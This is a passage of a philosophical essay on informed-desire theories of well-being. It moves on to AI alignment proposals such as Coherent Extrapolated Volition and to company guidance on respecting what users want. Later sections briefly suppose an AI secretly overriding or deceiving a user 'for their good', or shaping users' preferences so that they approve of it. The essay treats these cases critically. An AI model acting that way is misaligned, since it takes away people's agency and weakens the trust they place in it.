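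Railton can reply that A+ knows how A's life feels to A, who has never had the advisor's powers and doesn't miss them. If A+ really considers what to want in A's place, the contrast between their lives should not affect the advice. But Railton concedes that A+ may be unable to set aside his present desires. To correct for their influence, we would need some idea of what A+ would want if he could set them aside. This is fairly easy to judge when the advisor is horrified by a pleasant human life, but much harder when the farmer pities the sailor.

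### An advisor with no character of her own

Rosati's first objection was that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Her second is that the informed self may be impossible. Norlin explains this second objection by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Your tastes will be the same whether you choose licorice or peach. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them.

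An ordinary person must already have a certain character to appreciate either of two possible lives fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character to suit each one, and Rosati doubts that any independent personality would be left to prefer one life to the other. Norlin thinks she shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

Campbell grants that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same moment. But you can't fully appreciate the tastes of chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, and people compare those easily. This is a good reply to the claim that comparison requires simultaneous appreciation. It leaves open whose preferences the advisor should use, because someone comparing flavors keeps her own tastes throughout.

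Campbell also considers an advisor who becomes obtuse again whenever he leaves the lives he has been experiencing. Campbell expects that seeing so many other points of view would make the advisor less obtuse. That is plausible, but it means that gathering the information changes the advisor's character, so a sympathetic advisor would be judging the choice between sympathy and obtuseness.

J. David Velleman made a related criticism of Brandt in 1988. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's psychology to make her fully informed. Velleman thought there may be "many different alterations that would do the trick", and different alterations might lead to different desires.

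If informed desires determine what is good for Ines, there is no independent right answer we could use to choose between alterations. Letting Ines choose how to become informed doesn't solve this, because she may have no opinion, or one she would change if she knew more. Asking her informed self doesn't help either, because the version who farmed first and the version who went to sea first may each approve of the experiences that shaped her own desires.

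### Comparing lives in pairs

Campbell tries to avoid these conflicts by changing what the informed self has to decide. His advisor can experience any life from the inside, remembering nothing else while she is there. She then compares two lives at a time and says which was more satisfying, repeating the experience whenever she is unsure. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for each that is too close to call, and none for a loss.

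The points help because close comparisons don't always produce a clear order. Suppose the advisor can't tell whether X is more satisfying than Y, or Y than Z, but can tell that X is more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y gets two and Z gets one.

Campbell expects any two competent advisors to rank possible lives in roughly the same order. On this view, how satisfying an experience is depends on how it felt at the time, so an advisor who later judges it differently has misremembered it. It therefore wouldn't matter whether Ines's informed self visited the farm or the ship first. Each life would have a level of satisfaction for the Ines who lived only that life, and the advisor would report that level.

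This answers several of Sobel's objections, but it has a considerable drawback. Campbell ranks lives by felt satisfaction, not by what the informed self wants for the actual self. He acknowledges that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that most people would hopefully not want that life even if they knew this. He suggests that a fuller theory might start with his ranking and then mark some lives down for being immoral or inauthentic. Someone would have to decide by how much, and informed selves with different values could disagree.

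Sobel later became more optimistic about comparing lives in pairs. According to Bramble's review of *From Valuing to Value*, Sobel's 2016 collection of essays, Sobel suspects in a postscript to his 1994 paper that a theory based on desires need not put so much experience into one consciousness. A series of comparisons between pairs of possible futures might be enough, without comparing every option with every other. This would make the advisor's task smaller, but Ines has only two options, and her informed selves still disagree about them.

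The postscript also mentions theories that judge each life separately. If a person's preferences within a life were 74 percent satisfied, for example, that figure would determine how much the life benefited her. Nobody would have to compare the farm with the sea from a single point of view. But a life that taught Ines to want very little could score extremely well.

Bramble calls the 1994 argument the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years and is not satisfied by either reply. He doubts that comparing someone's possible lives in pairs could produce a reasonably detailed ranking of them. He also asks how a person's preferences about her own life can be informed enough to have authority if she knows little about the other lives she might have led. Sobel nevertheless thinks the approach is worth defending. In his 2009 reply to Enoch, he described informed-desire accounts as the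 most plausible theories of well-being available.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives some support to the premises of Sobel's original argument. Paul discusses experiences, such as having a child, that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change their basic preferences. If there are such experiences, it is more likely that having them would change an imaginary advisor's preferences too. Paul's main concern is how someone could choose rationally before having such an experience. The advisor could have the experience first, so this problem does not by itself show that there is no fact about which life would be better.

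### Asking for less information

Norlin suggests requiring only that a person know what she is capable of knowing. Rosati's arguments would not affect this requirement, because they apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati herself uses a modest standard, "ordinary optimal conditions", when she explains how a person's good must connect with that person's concerns. In these conditions, someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

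Such an advisor would be much more like the actual person and much less likely to go mad. But Ines may be able to know only one of the two lives thoroughly, the farm life or the sea life. The advisor would then have to judge the other from the outside, and her advice might depend on which one she happened to know better.

Don Loeb objected in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that if the information is limited to the science of a person's own day, her good depends implausibly on how much scientists have discovered. A woman giving birth in 1800, for instance, would have benefited from a doctor who washed his hands, even though nobody at the time could have explained why.

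Loeb also doubted that anyone could live long enough to learn everything relevant, or could go through so many experiences without becoming bored or bitter. These problems seem less serious for an imaginary advisor. She can have as much time as she needs, and Campbell's advisor forgets a life before each repetition, so she can't get bored with it.

Mark Murphy went further in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999) and returned to actual desires. If what Ines actually wants determines her good, nobody has to construct an informed Ines, so the theory avoids the problems of amnesia, madness and an advisor who thinks Ines would be better off dead. It still has to deal with ill-informed desires, perhaps by counting only intrinsic desires, as Hubin proposed.

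But actual desires also change with the life a person leads, so comparing lives can be difficult even without appealing to an informed self. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and will prefer being married if she doesn't. He argues that a view can become incoherent if it uses preferences to determine which of two lives is better for a person and desires to determine whether each is good for her. Ines may well be glad of whichever life she chooses, but her preferences don't provide a stable way to compare the two either.

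### Living with an incomplete ranking

A full-information theorist could accept that some lives have no definite ranking, just as there is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain. A definition that supplied an exact height would probably be a bad one. Railton already allows for ties, which he thinks make a person's good "just pluralistic".

Ines's case is different because neither of her informed selves finds the two lives equally appealing. If the farm and the sea were tied, adding a new tractor to the farm would make farming the better life. But the informed self who went to sea first would still prefer the sea. The theorist therefore has to say that the two lives are not precisely comparable, which concedes more than allowing ties does.

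The theorist could make that concession by counting a life as better for Ines only when all her suitably informed selves prefer it. They might all advise her against a third life spent in a job she would hate under any conditions. Lonnie's case would be unaffected, since every informed version of him would presumably want him to have clear fluids. The theorist would still have to explain which selves are suitable and exclude, for example, one whose preferences came from brainwashing.

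On this version, full information could rule out many mistakes without always identifying the best life. It would settle what Lonnie should drink but not whether Ines should farm or go to sea, and it might also fail to settle many decisions about whether to marry, emigrate or have children.

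## Should an AI act on what people would want if they knew more?

Philosophers can leave Ines's choice unsettled, but someone building a very powerful AI has to give it some goal. Telling it to do whatever people ask is risky, because people ask for things by mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, wherever their wishes would agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The proposal is for a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human, but the companies that build today's chatbots face a smaller version of the same problem.

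### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and knows that it is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is for box B. He wants box A only because he thinks the diamond is in it, and he will regret his choice as soon as he looks inside, so a helper who knows this doesn't really help him by simply handing him box A.

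CEV does more than correct factual mistakes like this one. It also covers what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people's values develop through contact with others. To explain the second, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, although Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Railton's method changes Fred less, since Fred-Plus would lose his hatred only if learning more dispelled it.

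The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. This differs from a majority vote, since a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused one held by 60 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should keep them from being turned into paperclips without interfering in their choice of toppings.

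Yudkowsky expected some wishes to be hard to extrapolate. A person's extrapolated wishes have "spread" when they are unpredictable, as Ines's may be, and "muddle" when they conflict, as with Bykvist's person who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and married if she doesn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person now. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short, but he might not understand a very distant wish at all. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

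CEV was also only a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated volition could replace it with a different kind of AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

### From bleach to milk

Working out what humanity would want seems to require some way of working out what each person would want. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson called this "Personal CEV" and compared it with ideal-advisor accounts. They gave the example of a person who wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains water, when really it contains bleach. Yudkowsky used the same example in a reply to them, to explain how an AI might extrapolate someone's volition:

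1. The AI observes the person and builds a model that predicts his decisions. The model predicts that he will drink from the glass.
2. The AI separates what the person ultimately values from what he believes. He values water and believes that the glass contains it.
3. The AI replaces his beliefs in the model with its own, more accurate ones, including the fact that the glass contains bleach.
4. The AI runs the model again, and the modelled person now wants water from somewhere else.

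These steps work for Lonnie too. The AI would predict that he will ask for milk, because he wants to settle his stomach, craves something familiar and does not know that he is dehydrated. Once the AI has corrected his beliefs in its model, the modelled Lonnie would ask for clear fluids. He might ask for 7-Up, which is clear and reminds him of home.

Much of the difficulty is in the second step. Lonnie may want milk only because he thinks it will make him feel better, or he may simply want milk and not care much about his stomach. An AI that watched him order would see the same behaviour either way, but correcting his beliefs would change the order only in the first case. Yudkowsky conceded that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

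Even if the AI could separate values from beliefs perfectly, it could still go wrong in the last step, where it predicts what an informed person would choose, because informed people sometimes choose things they wish they didn't want. Sidgwick's champagne drinker already knows that he will feel ill, so correcting his beliefs would not change his choice. The procedure also has the problem of the film times, because a modelled person who has all the AI's knowledge no longer wants to look anything up. To avoid this, the AI would have to ask the modelled person for advice, as Railton does with A+.

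The procedure helps most when a want is a mistaken means to something else. The man with the bleach ultimately wants water, and Lonnie wants to recover. The procedure helps less with the tactless person, who may have no false beliefs about her friends' feelings and simply not care. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues more generally that an AI guided by informed and instrumentally rational preferences could avoid many errors, but that, according to Hume, such preferences are compatible with any end, including harming oneself or others.

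Arbital therefore adds two kinds of improvement, considering more arguments and knowing oneself better. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes might stop if he realized how bitter he is towards the people who wear them. People do change in these ways, but to model such a change the AI has to predict how the person would respond to an argument, which takes more than adding a fact about the Capulets to what he knows. His response may also depend on which argument he hears first, so Railton's big "if" about the order of learning is a practical problem for whoever designs the AI.

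### A definition or a method?

Railton defines a person's good, while Muehlhauser and Williamson describe Personal CEV as a technique for finding out what is of value to a person, accurately enough for an AI to act on. A wrong answer in one odd case is a serious problem for a definition, but a method can give some wrong answers and still be useful.

This makes vagueness less of a problem. If Ines's informed selves disagree about the farm and the sea, an AI can leave the decision to her. Arbital takes a similar approach to the case of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but the AI could still let the person choose and make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. It would be less helpful for the AI to give a vegetarian pepperoni on the grounds that they would like the taste best.

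But the contrast between definition and method is less sharp than it looks. We can call a watch slow because the time does not depend on the watch. Similarly, we can say that an AI has made a small error about Ines's good only if we have some account of what her good is, and Yudkowsky seems to want CEV to supply one. He compares it with programming a computer to play chess. Telling the programmer that the computer should make wise and well-informed moves is useless. The programmer needs a precise definition of winning, which determines what perfect play would be and gives the program something to approximate. If the extrapolation procedure defines the target for human values in the same way, any flaw in the procedure is a flaw in the target, and more computing power won't correct it.

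### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson tested Personal CEV against Sobel's four objections, about disagreement between informed selves, poor judgement after amnesia, madness, and a preference for death. They thought all four could apply, depending on how the AI extrapolates. They then considered a variant inspired by the parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for dealing with uncertainty between ethical theories. In this variant, the AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing in different ways. Some of them form a parliament, where they vote and trade.

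Ines's parliament might include a woman who has farmed for thirty years and another who has spent thirty years at sea. Suppose the sailor cares more about travelling than about ships, and the farmer needs Ines at home only from spring until the harvest. They could agree that Ines should take the farm and travel every winter, even if neither would have suggested this on her own.

Muehlhauser and Williamson argued that the parliament avoids three of the objections. Voting and trading turn the selves' conflicting views into a decision, and the two objections about amnesia don't arise, because nobody has to live several lives and forget them. They conceded that the last objection still seems to apply, since a member used to a much better life might be biased against the person's actual life.

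They also admitted other problems. No member has experienced all the possible lives, so each may misjudge the unfamiliar ones. If most of the lives open to Ines would drive her mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". And if the simulations have to be very accurate, the AI might create beings to whom it has moral responsibilities.

The answer to the first objection is also less complete than it seems. With two farmers and one sailor, a simple vote favours the farm, and adding two more sailors reverses the result. The selves' preferences don't determine how many of each should have seats. This may be tolerable in a method if every likely result is acceptable, but the vote doesn't show that the winning life is better for Ines.

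The rules for trading can do more damage. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in Bostrom's original proposal. If the members of that parliament fail to agree, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of the members want to create hell for everyone else, the rest would create heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, failing to agree is worth (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01 to an ordinary member. An empty future would be better, so the malicious 1 percent could demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm. The note concerns a parliament of humanity, but one self-hating version of Ines could cause similar trouble in her parliament.

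In his reply to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Yudkowsky suggested an answer to the objection about death. People typically feel losses about two to two and a half times as strongly as equal gains, so an informed self might see the actual person's life as an enormous loss compared with its own. Such judgements depend on the starting point and can be inconsistent, so the AI would have to convert them into judgements about outcomes anyway. The informed self could then use an accurate model of the actual person to see how much she would enjoy an improvement. This would remove the bias Sobel described if that bias comes from an exaggerated sense of loss, but it would not help if the informed self had come to believe, for example, that a life without mathematics is not worth living.

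Yudkowsky also doubted that the correct judgement of a life is always the one you would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather the AI predicted how his current values would judge possible future experiences, including how far those values favour satisfying any desires he later acquires.

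The heroin example is persuasive because we already think addiction distorts judgement. Ines's love of ships' engines would also come from the life it would lead her to recommend, but hardly anyone would dismiss it for that reason. Her current values may not help the AI distinguish the two cases, because at twenty she may have no view about how much a future love of engines should count. Relying on current values would also let the tactless person reject any advice to become kinder. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his suggestion mostly made Sobel's objection part of the problem of constructing a volition, rather than answering it.

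### Asking people to reflect

Some researchers have looked for ways to help actual people reflect, instead of simulating their informed selves. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes dialogues in which a language model helps users clarify their values and put them into words, so that an AI system can act on them. The approach assumes that people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, rather than having them in advance. It could help someone like Ines, who has not yet decided what matters to her. It would do less for Lonnie, because he could reflect on his values without discovering that he is dehydrated.

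*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) discusses asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. This resembles the bleach procedure, except that the person imagines the correction himself. The paper calls it an improvement on ordinary feedback, in which people tend to favour answers that feel right given what they already believe. But those beliefs can also distort their answers to the hypothetical question. The paper therefore recommends making factual accuracy a minimum requirement for AI, and measuring it with forecasting scores and similar tests instead of users' approval. An AI that met this requirement would tell Lonnie that milk will make him worse, even if he would rate a more comforting answer higher. The requirement would not determine what the AI should do if he still wanted the milk.

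*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a further problem for any method that relies on what people want after talking to an AI. The conversations help to form people's preferences, so if developers judge an AI only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, they cannot distinguish an AI that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want. A user's later approval is therefore weak evidence that the AI served them well, just as an addict's enthusiasm for heroin is weak evidence that heroin is good for them.

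### Informing Lonnie and overriding him

Even if an AI knew exactly what Lonnie-Plus would want, it would still have to decide how to act on it. Yudkowsky says a helper could, for example, advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. Fred makes an informed choice only if the helper advises him or lets him look. Similarly, an AI could tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated, bring him clear fluids when he asks for milk, or make sure he can't find any milk.

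Railton's account of Lonnie's good does not justify imposing it on him. If Lonnie cares about running his own life, Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, might object to the interference and want him to have the facts and the final say, even if he ends up with a worse stomach ache. The bleach case is different because there may be no time to explain, and the man would presumably be grateful to anyone who knocked the glass out of his hand.

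Yudkowsky has one rule for friends and another for extremely powerful AIs. A friend should not extrapolate beyond what the other person would readily agree with, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. But suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred angrily orders it to obey. Yudkowsky does not think the genie would help Fred by granting the wish, and sees little moral difference between killing him this way and shooting him.

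He did suggest that a powerful AI should give wishes that people can't yet understand much more weight as warnings than as instructions. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. But before finishing the essay, he reclassified this as a rule that humanity might choose later, and was no longer sure that it belonged in the AI's initial design.

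The companies' guidance for current models is closer to the rule for friends. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's AI model Claude should consider users' deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, while respecting their right to make decisions within their own lives. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way.

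The constitution also applies a test of informed endorsement to reliance on AI, which is acceptable in forms that the person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who wants to become a better programmer might regret letting Claude do all the work. Claude should avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous.

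OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise this possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not act as though the user had already made the decision it predicts. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

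OpenAI, then, treats a prediction about someone's informed wishes as a reason to talk to them, whereas CEV would have an AI act on the prediction. Under a similar principle in *SIGMA* (2026), AI models should make the risks clear and then respect people's choices about their own lives, because those people will live with the consequences. On this approach, an AI should tell Lonnie that he may be dehydrated and recommend clear fluids, then help him find milk if he still wants it.

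An AI can respect Lonnie's choice and still tell him what he doesn't know. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, has a category for replies that leave a decision with the user, and one of its examples includes the words "you know your situation best". Lonnie doesn't know his situation best, and an AI that told him he did would leave him with his mistake. *Positive Alignment* (2026) questions whether an AI that merely follows instructions and causes no observable harm is ideal, and argues that AI should actively help people flourish. Telling Lonnie that he is dehydrated would be a modest way of doing that.

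Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy because a user who would regret sending it probably already cares about the consequences. It would be harder if the tactless person asked for help with a blunt message listing a friend's faults. GPT could point out that the message will hurt, but she may already know that and not mind. OpenAI's approach would apparently leave the decision to her, even if a more sympathetic version of her would be ashamed of the message.
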